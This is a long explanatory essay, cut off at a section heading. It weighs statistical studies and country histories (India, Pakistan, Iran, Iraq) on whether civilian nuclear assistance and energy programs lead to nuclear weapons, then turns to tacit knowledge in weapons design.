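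To make the comparison fairer, Kroenig matched each yearly observation of a recipient with the most similar observation he could find from a country without sensitive help. After matching, the large gap in long-running rivalries almost disappeared, with such a rival present in 77 percent of the recipients' observations and 74 percent of the others'. The two groups also became nearly equal in industrial capacity. The estimated effect of the help still rose, to about 13 times.

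That is decent evidence that rivalry and industry don't explain everything. But researchers can match countries only on things they can measure, and the most important difference may be how much a government wants a bomb. Two countries can have similar incomes, rivals and factories while only one has a leader determined to get nuclear weapons.

Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, explain why the usual measures capture motive poorly. Etel Solingen has long argued that governments whose political supporters benefit from the world economy are less inclined to seek nuclear weapons. Statistical studies often try to capture this with a country's trade as a share of its economy. But South Korea's president Park Chung-hee turned toward the world economy in 1964, when the country still traded very little, so his government would have looked closed by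 this measure just as it was opening up. Kroenig included trade in his models and found that it made no clear difference, but this is weak evidence against Solingen's theory if trade is the wrong measure.

### Too few bombs for confident statistics

Kroenig's data include thousands of yearly observations, but only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of those had received sensitive assistance. More observations of countries that did not build nuclear weapons would add little evidence about why others did.

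His main adjusted model uses nine variables to explain at most nine acquisitions. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per variable, which would be ninety here. With so few acquisitions, a model can fit the past closely by chance, and the usual formulas may understate the uncertainty.

Kroenig tested how much his result depended on individual countries. Sensitive assistance remained significant when he removed China, Israel or Pakistan one at a time, but not when he removed any two of them. He didn't find this surprising, because removing two leaves only one country that received sensitive help and then acquired a bomb. Still, the test shows that the figure of 711 percent depends on very few countries.

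Kroenig lists only twelve recipients of sensitive nuclear assistance, so classifying one country differently could noticeably change his results. He describes Egypt as a country that sought a nuclear supplier for decades and kept being refused, yet his list includes Egypt for French help with reprocessing in 1980. He acknowledges that the line between sensitive and other help is often unclear in practice.

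The political scientist Mark Bell tested the wider body of statistical research in 2016. According to Solingen and Malnight, he ran models with many combinations of variables to see which relationships persisted. He also fitted models to some of the cases and checked how well they predicted the rest. He then used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees and can find complicated patterns that ordinary regressions miss.

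Bell found that none of the variables he tested consistently explained or predicted proliferation. The published models predicted new cases little better than a very simple one. He also criticized studies for assuming that a factor has the same effect in every place and period. That assumption is a particular problem for research on nuclear assistance between 1950 and 2000, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed the conditions of nuclear trade partway through. Help with a reactor in 1955 may have carried a different risk from similar help in 1990.

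Solingen and Malnight agree with most of this but think experts already knew how limited the statistics were. They recommend combining statistics with detailed comparisons of countries, which can show how a government reached its decision. They also doubt that the yearly observations are independent, as many statistical methods assume. For example, China's bomb affected what India wanted, and later Chinese help affected what Pakistan could build.

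Bell's results weaken the claim that researchers have measured the effect of nuclear assistance but, as he pointed out, they don't show that the effect is zero. Nine acquisitions are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Suppose that half the world's countries received some kind of help and that the help doubled their risk of acquiring a bomb. On average, six of the nine acquisitions would then be in countries that received help. But if the help did nothing, a split at least as uneven as six to three would still occur by chance about half the time. Even with 18 weapons programs instead of nine acquisitions, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

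## Why did most nuclear energy programs not lead to weapons?

Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had nuclear power reactors running or under construction and never pursued nuclear weapons. Some of them, including Finland, Japan and both Germanys, faced serious military threats. Miller compiled the list to argue against the traditional view that civilian reactors often lead to bombs. He accepts that an energy program makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also makes a weapons program easier for other governments to notice and gives them more to take away in response.

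### Reactors and the start of weapons programs

Seventeen countries pursued nuclear weapons between 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to an electricity grid, and 2009. Ten of them had an energy program at some point during the pursuit, but the timing weakens the apparent link. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after they had started on weapons. The energy program came first in Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these five, only Argentina already had a working power reactor, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

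Miller used records for every country in every year from 1954 to 2000 to test whether countries with reactors were more likely to start pursuing weapons the following year. The one-year gap makes it less likely that the weapons program led to the reactor.

| What counts as an energy program | Yearly chance of starting pursuit, with a program | Yearly chance, without one | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
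| A reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% (780 country-years) | 0.20% (5,418 country-years) | 0.10 |
| A reactor operating | 0.17% (592 country-years) | 0.25% (5,606 country-years) | 0.70 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if energy programs made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if its *p*-value is below 0.05, and neither comparison meets that threshold.

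The two comparisons also give opposite results, which can happen because all these percentages are based on about 15 starts. Multiplying the rates by the country-years gives about 4 starts with an energy program and 11 without under the broad definition, or 1 and 14 under the narrow one. Three starts happened while a country was building its first reactors, and moving them from one group to the other reverses the result.

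How Iran is classified noticeably changes the result. Iran began building a power reactor at Bushehr in 1975, but work stopped during the war with Iraq, when Iran also started its weapons program. If Iran's start is counted with the countries that had no active energy program, the split becomes 3 to 12, and the rates become about 0.38 percent with an energy program and 0.22 percent without one. If energy programs had no effect, four or more of the 15 starts would fall in the energy group about 11 percent of the time, and three or more about 29 percent.

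WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, accused Miller of favoring the comparison that suited him. The group wrongly called the 0.51 percent result statistically significant, but it had a good reason to prefer the broad definition. A country building its first reactor is already training engineers and buying foreign equipment, so under the traditional view, the danger should begin before the reactor runs.

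### Allowing for wealth and industry

Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which would help them build a bomb with or without reactors. Miller therefore ran nine regression models, combining three measures of an energy program with three sets of other factors. The measures were whether a country had a reactor operating or under construction, whether it had one operating, and how many it had operating. The first set of factors included only the passage of time. The second added industrial capacity and income, and the third added political conditions such as rivalries, recent military disputes and nuclear-armed allies.

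In seven of the nine models, countries with energy programs were less likely to start pursuing weapons, but none of the nine results was statistically significant. The result closest to significance was in the opposite direction, and came from a model that used the broad definition and controlled only for time. Its coefficient of 1.0 means that countries with energy programs had e^1.0, or about 2.7, times the odds of starting (*p* = 0.09). When Miller dropped Iran from that model, the multiple fell to about 2.1 and the *p*-value rose to 0.26.

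Controlling for income and industry reduced the figure for reactors from 2.7 to 1.4. In the same model, the odds for countries with substantial industry were 7.24 times those for countries without it. Most of the apparent effect of reactors therefore came from the income and industry of the countries that build them. Kroenig's results on acquisition also suggested that a country's own industry mattered more than foreign help.

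Miller deliberately did not control for some factors that other researchers include, such as nuclear cooperation agreements and the supply of nuclear engineers. If reactors lead to weapons by increasing the supply of engineers, comparing countries with equal numbers of engineers would hide that effect. Leaving these factors out gave him the best chance of finding evidence for the traditional view.

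With only fifteen starts, as with Kroenig's nine acquisitions, a study can miss a real effect. If an energy program doubled the yearly chance of starting a weapons program, from 0.20 to 0.40 percent, the 780 country-years would produce about three starts on average. The simple comparison would need at least five to be significant, which would happen only a little over a fifth of the time, so a study of this size would usually miss the doubling.

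Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power, but argues that if a shortage of data were the only problem, the estimates should be large and positive but imprecise, whereas most are small and negative. This is a good argument against the view that reactors are a powerful cause of weapons programs. It is weaker against a modest effect, because the odds of a weapons program are still 40 percent higher in one model after accounting for industry, his best-known alternative explanation.

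### Reactors and the completion of a bomb

Among countries that pursued nuclear weapons, those with an energy program succeeded only slightly more often than those without one, which is weak evidence that the programs helped them finish a bomb. Four of the nine countries that had an energy program at the end of their pursuit acquired nuclear weapons (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), as did three of the eight that had none (China, Israel and North Korea). The success rates are 44 and 37.5 percent, and a different outcome in one country could reverse which is higher.

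That country is North Korea, where an international consortium began building a power reactor in 2002 and stopped the next year, three years before the first North Korean nuclear test. Miller counts North Korea as having no energy program, partly because it kept its own reactors secret for years and satellite images showed no power lines connected to them. If it is counted as having one, the success rates become 50 percent for countries with energy programs and 28.5 percent for those without. He concedes that this is a substantial difference in the direction the traditional view predicts, though it is still far from statistically significant. Two other datasets, which date the weapons programs differently, give little support to the traditional view whichever group North Korea is in.

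WISE International would reclassify Australia and Iraq instead. John Gorton, Australia's prime minister from 1968 to 1971, pushed for a power reactor and later said that part of its appeal was the option of a bomb. Iraq used a professed interest in nuclear power to send hundreds of scientists abroad for training, and many of them later worked on weapons. Neither country got a bomb, so counting both as having energy programs would lower the success rate for countries with such programs to 4 in 11 and raise the rate for countries without them to 3 in 6. That would help Miller's argument about finishing a bomb, but both cases support a different objection, that a plan for nuclear power can assist a weapons program even if nobody builds the reactor.

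The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that recent weapons projects have done much worse than earlier ones. Civilian nuclear technology became far more widespread over the same decades, so access to it can't be the main reason projects succeed or fail.

### How well does anything predict a weapons program?

Reactors are one of many proposed causes of proliferation that predict it poorly. Mark Bell tested 31 of them in 2016, about two for each of the 15 weapons program starts in Miller's data.

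With 31 candidate variables, a researcher can easily find a model in which a favored cause looks important. There are 4,060 ways to combine one chosen variable with three of the other 30. That is why Bell tried so many combinations, and why it matters that none of the variables held up consistently. Solingen and Malnight note that some variables fitted the cases used to build a model better than they predicted new ones, which often happens when a model reflects chance patterns in its data.

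This is a reason to doubt confident findings on both sides. Fuhrmann's link between peaceful agreements and weapons programs might not hold with a different choice of variables, and Miller's figure of 7.24 for industry might not either.

Bell also suggested why a real cause might look weak. A military threat affects a decision only after leaders have interpreted it, so a count of hostile neighbors is a poor measure of how threatened they feel. The usual models also often miss causes that work indirectly. An energy program could well be such a cause. It might train engineers who make a bomb affordable twenty years later, when a crisis gives the government a reason to want one.

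The causes of proliferation may also have changed over time. Jeffrey Kaplow tested this in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) by building models from one span of years, checking how well they predicted proliferation in other periods, and repeating this with successive spans. He found that the causes had shifted. An average for 1954 to 2000 may therefore not describe any particular decade well. Miller reran his own analysis on the years after 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty already existed, and again found no significant link, but he had even fewer cases.

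### Easier to notice

If energy programs give a country useful skills and equipment, something must offset that advantage, because the overall link is so weak. The first of Miller's two restraints is detection. A country buys equipment for its nuclear energy program from foreign companies, which gives intelligence agencies a chance to watch or infiltrate the program. Its reactors, laboratories and scientists are known, and inspectors usually visit the main sites.

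Miller tested this with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Two other political scientists, Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, had judged whether each assessment was accurate or had underestimated or overestimated the program's progress. His percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Assessment of the weapons program | Country with an energy program | Country without one |
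|---|---|---|
| Too low | 4 of 27 (14.8%) | 17 of 33 (51.5%) |
| Accurate | 10 of 27 (37%) | 11 of 33 (33%) |
| Too high | 13 of 27 (48.1%) | 5 of 33 (15.2%) |

American analysts were far less likely to underestimate a country if it had an energy program, but they were hardly more accurate, because overestimates mostly replaced the underestimates. The reactors seem to have made them more suspicious rather than better informed, which is enough for Miller's argument if suspicion leads to pressure. However, governments choose which assessments to declassify, and the 60 assessments of 15 countries aren't independent, because an agency that misjudges a country one year will often misjudge it the next.

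Iraq shows the opposite error. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) found no identifiable Iraqi weapons program, and thought that Iraq's chances of a nuclear capability by the 1990s depended on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, with little outside notice. It was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

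Among countries pursuing weapons, those with nuclear energy programs also faced American sanctions more often. Between 1945 and 2000, the United States had nonproliferation sanctions in place against them in 29 percent of the years they pursued weapons, compared with 8.9 percent for countries without reactors. The gap remained when Miller controlled for whether the country was an American ally or adversary, and for the stricter sanctions laws that Congress passed in the 1970s.

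### More to lose

The second restraint is the threat of sanctions, which hurt more when a country depends on nuclear trade. Most power reactors need enriched uranium fuel, and most countries import it. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power plants, but only 12 made the fuel rods for the common light water type. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as did all five main reactor suppliers. A country that built a bomb could therefore lose its fuel supply and much of its electricity.

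Taiwan provides the most direct evidence. It imported more than 80 percent of its energy in the 1970s and was counting on nuclear power to reduce its dependence on oil. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands about their nuclear program. Most said Taiwan had to accept the demands, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

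South Korea faced a similar threat after the 1973 oil crisis, and Canada also threatened to withhold reactors unless South Korea gave up plans for a reprocessing plant. Both Taiwan and South Korea ended their weapons programs in the late 1970s. But the United States was also threatening to withdraw military protection and aid, so nobody can say how much the fuel mattered by itself.

Swedish officials designed their nuclear energy program to support a bomb, but it ended up making one harder to build. In the late 1940s, they planned reactors that would produce electricity and, as a by-product, plutonium. The reactors then came to rely on American heavy water, which Sweden could not use for weapons without violating the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963, officials had concluded that reactors using American enriched fuel made more financial sense, and those reactors would be subject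 to American inspections.

Japan has many reasons not to build a bomb, including American protection, strong public opposition, and its own nuclear industry. After North Korea's 2006 test, industry officials opposed even considering nuclear weapons because they worried the discussion might harm Japan's plans for reprocessing fuel.

Miller describes these four countries as easy cases for his theory because all are friendly to the United States and likely to yield to American pressure. They make it plausible that the restraint works, but they don't show how often.

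Sanctions have a poor reputation for stopping weapons programs. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argued that this is because governments that depend heavily on the United States anticipate sanctions and never start a program, while those that start anyway have little to lose from them. In Miller's data, sanctions since the late 1970s had not halted programs already under way, but the threat of sanctions had discouraged dependent countries from starting one.

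### When the restraints fail

France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programs, and in each case the threat of sanctions was weak. France finished its bomb before the United States adopted a stronger policy in response to China's 1964 test. South African leaders believed sanctions would continue because of apartheid whether or not they gave up the bomb. The United States imposed nonproliferation sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, but later waived them when other foreign policy goals seemed more urgent.

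WISE International argues that the United States further weakened the threat of punishment through its civilian nuclear deal, which opened nuclear trade to India even though India had built a bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American ally such as Japan or South Korea might now expect any punishment to be brief.

Miller worried more about American nuclear exports. In a shorter account for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he warned in 2017 that the United States was losing the trade that had given it this influence. Russia, which had become the dominant exporter, had a good record on nonproliferation overall, but its relations with Washington were deteriorating. The United States can make other threats, such as cutting off access to its banks and markets, and it used broad economic sanctions of that kind to bring Iran to a nuclear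 agreement in 2015.

Bell et al. (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, also attribute the success of American nonproliferation policy partly to the country's strength in civilian nuclear energy. They argue that it also depended on support from both political parties, so that other governments could expect American threats and promises to outlast an election. If the restraints depend on American power and bipartisan support, the weak historical link between reactors and bombs could become stronger without any change in the technology.

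### Why the studies disagree

Fuhrmann found that peaceful nuclear cooperation made weapons programs more likely, while Miller found no clear effect of energy programs. Their findings differ partly because they classified countries differently. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. These include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which all pursued nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann counts these five as having nuclear cooperation, at least after they signed, while Miller counts them as having no energy program. Because there have been so few weapons programs, these five cases could account for much of the disagreement.

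Miller suggests that the restraints themselves explain some of the rest. A power program is expensive and conspicuous, and losing it would damage the whole economy. Losing a training agreement or a small aid project would do a country far less harm, so threatening to end one does little to restrain it, and with a published file there is even less to withdraw. If so, modest technical help could be riskier than a power program because it provides some of the same knowledge without creating the same dependence. Reverse causation would produce the same pattern, though, since a government that mainly wants a bomb may sign agreements without building power plants.

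Kroenig's result is easier to reconcile with Miller's. Kroenig studied only sensitive assistance, while most energy programs never acquire an enrichment or reprocessing plant. An average over all energy programs would be a poor guide to the few that do.

The overall effect can also be near zero even when the technical effect is large. In the earlier example, a bomb would cost $6 billion from scratch or $4 billion with a civilian nuclear industry, and a threatened government values it at $5 billion. Suppose that without the industry there is a 20 percent chance of sanctions costing $2 billion, and with it a 50 percent chance of sanctions costing $4 billion. The expected cost of sanctions is then $0.4 billion without the industry and $2 billion with it, which brings the total cost of a bomb to $6.4 billion and $6 billion. The government doesn't build a bomb in either case, so a researcher who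 looked only at the outcomes would conclude that the industry made no difference. But if the threat of sanctions disappeared, the government would build a bomb only if it had the industry.

These outcomes do not capture the effect of energy programs on latent capability. In a dataset by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, 21 countries had built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of those had energy programs. Miller thinks several of them, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, would arguably have nuclear weapons today if the United States had not detected their progress and threatened or imposed sanctions. He considers latency much less dangerous than a finished arsenal, since a country without nuclear weapons cannot start a nuclear war.

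## What did particular countries take from civilian help?

India, Pakistan, Iran and Iraq all used foreign civilian nuclear technology in weapons work, though only India and Pakistan built a bomb. The histories of individual programs can show, at least roughly, which parts of the help their scientists used, while an average over many countries can't. The table lists the main things each weapons effort got from civilian sources, including anything stolen or sold illegally.

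| Country | People | Documents | Equipment | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Scientists trained in North America | Published reprocessing methods | Canadian research reactor | American heavy water |
| Pakistan | A.Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch contractor | Stolen centrifuge designs | Parts from European companies | Little of importance |
| Iran | Engineers trained abroad before 1979 | Centrifuge drawings, Chinese plans for a uranium plant | American research reactor, centrifuge parts | Research reactor fuel |
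| Iraq | Hundreds of scientists trained abroad | Declassified American research, German centrifuge drawings | French and Soviet reactors, industrial machinery | Research reactor fuel |

### India

Canada gave India the reactor that made the plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion. It provided the reactor as foreign aid under the Colombo Plan, which supported development in Asia. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's record of the agreement, Canada paid the external costs of designing and manufacturing the reactor, trained staff, and sent experts to help build and start it. India provided the site and the labor, and promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes.

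The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run, on the same condition. IAEA safeguards did not exist when Canada sold the reactor, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn points out, so both suppliers had to rely largely on India's word.

The reactor started up in 1960, and India began extracting plutonium from its spent fuel in 1964, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*. India used that plutonium in its 1974 nuclear test, as the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reported when the reactor closed. India maintained that it had kept its promise, because it considered the explosion peaceful too.

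Indian engineers, rather than Canada, built the plant that separated the plutonium. They used some American design work and methods that the United States had published in the 1950s. Training mattered most at this step. George Perkovich's history *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) reports that more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained at American nuclear facilities between 1955 and 1974.

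The reactor was probably still the most important item, since India had no other large source of plutonium free from inspection before 1974. The Canadian gift may have brought the first test forward by about a decade, because the bigger research reactor that India later built itself didn't start up until 1985. That estimate could be too low, since the engineers who built the second reactor had learned from the first, or too high, since a government in a hurry might have built it earlier.

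India accepted the reactor in 1956. China's first nuclear test, which gave India a pressing reason to want a bomb, came in 1964. This order suggests that India acquired the means to build a bomb before it had a motive, but Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's nuclear program, may have wanted to keep that option open from the start.

### Pakistan

Pakistan got its enrichment technology by theft. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up a company called Urenco to enrich uranium for power reactors, using fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. In 1972 one of Urenco's Dutch contractors hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe.

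Within a week of starting work, Khan visited Urenco's advanced plant at Almelo, according to a chronology from the Carnegie Endowment (2005). He had no official clearance for the plant, but he went back many times with his employers' consent. In September 1974, four months after India's test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Later that year, Urenco's Dutch partner gave him centrifuge documents to translate. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs and the names of companies that could supply parts.

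Accounts differ on when the Dutch became suspicious. The Carnegie Endowment writes that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started, because he kept asking about technical matters outside his own projects. According to *Part 1* (2021), an archive's account of the affair, the first concerns arose in 1975, and there are no grounds for thinking that he was collecting information for Pakistan before then. Safeguards would not have caught him in either case, because he took information rather than nuclear material.

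The designs were of little use without parts that Pakistan couldn't make. Its government therefore sent purchasing agents to its embassies abroad, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes. Other buyers worked through front companies and lied about who would use the goods. Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend of Khan's and one of his main suppliers, reportedly said he had worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies, though he had a reason to make the trade sound normal.

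*Nuclear Black Markets*, a study reviewed by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concluded that weak export controls and the fatalism of Western suppliers did most to help the buying network. Many suppliers reasoned that if they refused to sell, somebody else would. This conclusion covers the network, not the whole bomb program, and it doesn't make the stolen designs unimportant. Pakistan's buyers knew from the designs what to ask for, and Khan had spent more than three years among people who knew how the machines worked.

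Pakistan had decided to build a bomb before Khan joined the Dutch contractor. Bhutto committed the country to one in January 1972, after it lost a war with India. The theft gave Bhutto another way to get one. American pressure was discouraging other countries from helping Pakistan with reprocessing, and Nuclear Engineering International suggests that this may be why Pakistan concentrated on enrichment.

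Khan later became a supplier. North Korea, Libya and Iran benefited from his network, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*. Libya bought a nearly complete kit but still failed to build a bomb.

### Iran

In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Fuhrmann lists what the United States supplied while the shah was its ally: a research reactor in Tehran, enriched uranium to fuel it, and hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material. From 1988 to 1992, scientists working for the revolutionary government that replaced him secretly ran reprocessing experiments on material they had irradiated in the American reactor. They produced far too little plutonium for a weapon.

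Iran's later capability came mainly from enrichment. Khan's network supplied the drawings and many of the first parts, starting in 1987, so technology that Urenco had developed to fuel European power stations reached Iran about twelve years after Khan left the Netherlands. Iran took almost twenty more years to enrich uranium on any scale.

China's help to Iran was closer to sharing a design file. In the 1990s, China agreed to build a plant that would prepare uranium for enrichment. It withdrew in 1997 under American pressure but left the plans, and Iranian engineers built the plant themselves. The plans clearly helped, but they went to a country that already had many trained nuclear engineers. Ali Akbar Salehi, for example, earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977 and later ran Iran's Atomic Energy Organization.

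Khan's drawings and parts probably mattered most, because they helped Iran produce fissile material. The American reactor helped less directly, by giving Iran experience and trained staff.

Iran has always called its nuclear program peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran's known stockpile includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that it doesn't mean Iran has one.

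In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. A second war began on February 28, 2026, with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear sites also came under attack in that war, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

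By late November 2026, IAEA inspectors still had not returned to the Iranian sites bombed in 2025 or checked Iran's highly enriched uranium, which they would normally verify every month. They also did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant the day before the 2025 bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and the attack prevented the first inspection.

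Iran told the IAEA in November that monitoring talks could not proceed while the American president was threatening more attacks. Its security chief also repeated that the enriched uranium would stay in the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*.

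Iran has no known nuclear weapon, but it still has a latent capability that nobody outside the country can measure well. Bombing destroyed much of the equipment, and Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in 2025, but these attacks could not erase everything Iran's engineers had learned.

Since the June 2025 attacks, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel. That fits Miller's argument that openly supplied power reactors are easier to watch than the rest of a nuclear program.

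### Iraq

Iraq's most famous civilian nuclear purchase, the Osiraq research reactor, never made plutonium for a bomb. France supplied it for peaceful use and the IAEA applied safeguards to it, but Fuhrmann thinks Iraq probably intended to use it for weapons. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iran slightly damaged the reactor in 1980 and Israel destroyed it in 1981.

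Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who interviewed former Iraqi scientists, argues that the Israeli attack changed a loosely organized interest in nuclear weapons into a determined program. The scientists drew on wartime American research that the United States had since declassified. Later, engineers who had worked for a German centrifuge contractor sold them drawings and advice, and European companies sold them industrial machinery.

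Training was probably Iraq's most useful gain from civilian cooperation, because the scientists it had sent abroad could switch to enrichment once the reactor was gone. Fuhrmann notes that North Korean scientists trained in the Soviet Union and South African scientists trained in the United States also helped weapons programs. But trained people weren't enough for Iraq. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer attributes its slow progress largely to a weak state that managed the program badly.

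Iraq's quickest route to a bomb would have used civilian material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract enriched uranium from its French and Soviet research reactor fuel, which was still under safeguards. The Gulf War interrupted the work. Foreign suppliers had already enriched the uranium, so Iraq would have skipped the step on which it had spent most of the previous decade.

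### Countries that stopped at latency

Looking only at four countries that used civilian technology for weapons can make such misuse seem normal. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) take a much wider view in *Almost nuclear*, listing all the enrichment and reprocessing plants they could identify from 1939 to 2012. The original list had 241 plants, and a later version, documented as *nl_1.2_df*, has 253.

In the original count, 31 countries had built such plants, and only 10 of those countries acquired nuclear weapons. The ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, which dismantled its weapons.

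Some of the other 21 had also been interested in weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 22 of the 31 countries had at least one plant with a military purpose. If those 22 include the ten countries that built weapons, 12 countries had a military plant but never got a bomb, and nine had only civilian plants. Both categories are broad, however. A plant counts as military even if the armed forces only helped to run it, and a country counts as latent if it has a single laboratory.

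Japan received sensitive nuclear assistance and has a latent capability far beyond a laboratory, with both enrichment and reprocessing plants. RSIS notes that Japan has extracted plutonium from spent fuel at its Rokkasho plant. Japan owns about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for thousands of weapons, and stores most of it in Britain and France. Fuhrmann and Tkach suggest that Japan may have wanted to keep the option of a bomb, but they classify its plants as civilian because it had no weapons program.

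Sweden came closer to deciding to build a bomb. Its military scientists studied weapon design in the 1950s and 1960s, but the governing Social Democrats were divided and kept postponing the decision. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and later got much of its electricity from nuclear power. In 2012 it sent the United States a few kilograms of plutonium left over from its early research.

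The Netherlands is the best comparison with Pakistan because both countries had access to the same centrifuge technology. The Dutch had it first, along with the experts, the suppliers and a working plant, but they never tried to build a bomb. They were a NATO member under American protection, while Pakistan had just lost a war to a larger neighbor. The designs made enrichment easier in both countries, but the two used it differently because of politics.

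### What the histories add to the statistics

A count of cooperation agreements would miss some of the most important transfers, such as Khan's theft of centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. Fuhrmann and Tkach's measure of foreign help would also leave out the theft, because it excludes transfers that no government approved.

A history can sometimes also show whether a government wanted a bomb before it got help. Bhutto's decision came before Khan's theft, so the theft could have sped up Pakistan's program but cannot have started it. In Iran, the shah's government asked for the American reactor, and a revolutionary government later used it for secret experiments. The shah may have wanted a nuclear option too, but the later government's ambitions can't explain why the United States supplied the reactor in the 1950s and 1960s. Iran also shows that the first recipient's intentions offer limited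 reassurance, because equipment and trained people can outlast a government.

Historians still have to guess what would have happened without the help, as with India's decade. They also rely on witnesses with reputations to protect. Khan liked to present himself as the father of Pakistan's bomb, and his suppliers had good reason to describe their sales as routine.

Studying only the ten countries that built bombs could also mislead, by suggesting that foreign help usually leads to a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 27 of the 31 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants had foreign help with at least one plant. Since only four had none, at least six of the ten that built bombs must have had help.

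But at least 17 of the 21 countries that never built weapons had foreign help too. Even if all ten nuclear-armed countries received it, only 10 of the 27 recipients, or 37 percent, acquired a bomb. The help could still have been harmful, because many of these countries might never have had a plant without it.

India's use of its Canadian reactor looks less typical when compared with what other countries did with research reactors. Fuhrmann and Tkach identified 69 countries that had built one. 38 of them never developed enrichment or reprocessing, and only 10, or about 14 percent, acquired nuclear weapons. Even that figure overstates how often a civilian reactor led to a bomb, because the ten include the United States and the Soviet Union, which built their early reactors for their weapons programs.

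## How much can be learned from a design alone?

India, Pakistan, Iran and Iraq all got trained people or equipment along with their documents, so it is hard to tell how much the documents alone contributed. A few weapons programs that tried to build from somebody else's design provide better evidence. Anyone with the plans and materials could have built the weapon if explicit knowledge were enough, but the plans would have passed on only part of the capability if the work also took tacit knowledge.

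Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, made the best-known case for tacit knowledge in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They argued against the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared weapons work to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. If all the experienced designers died without training successors, much of the practical skill would be lost even though the physics textbooks survived.

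### What the designers underestimated

The physicists who started the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos expected an easy job. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought building the bomb would be simple once there was enough fissile material. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by early 1943, and many of the hardest remaining problems were in engineering.

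This history shows that turning an idea into a working device takes a lot of work, but it is weaker evidence that building from a finished design does. The staff at Los Alamos also produced drawings and measurements that later programs could have used without repeating the work.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories to find out what such records leave out. By then, designers had computer models with up to a million lines of code, but they described the models as approximations and said only an experienced person knew when to trust them. They considered a prediction within 25 percent of the measured explosive power pretty good. A new designer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and found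 it impossible.

The same difficulty arose in factories. Written specifications never covered everything, so production workers learned to fill the gaps. When a part had a small scratch, for example, a designer had to judge whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

### Programs that had the plans

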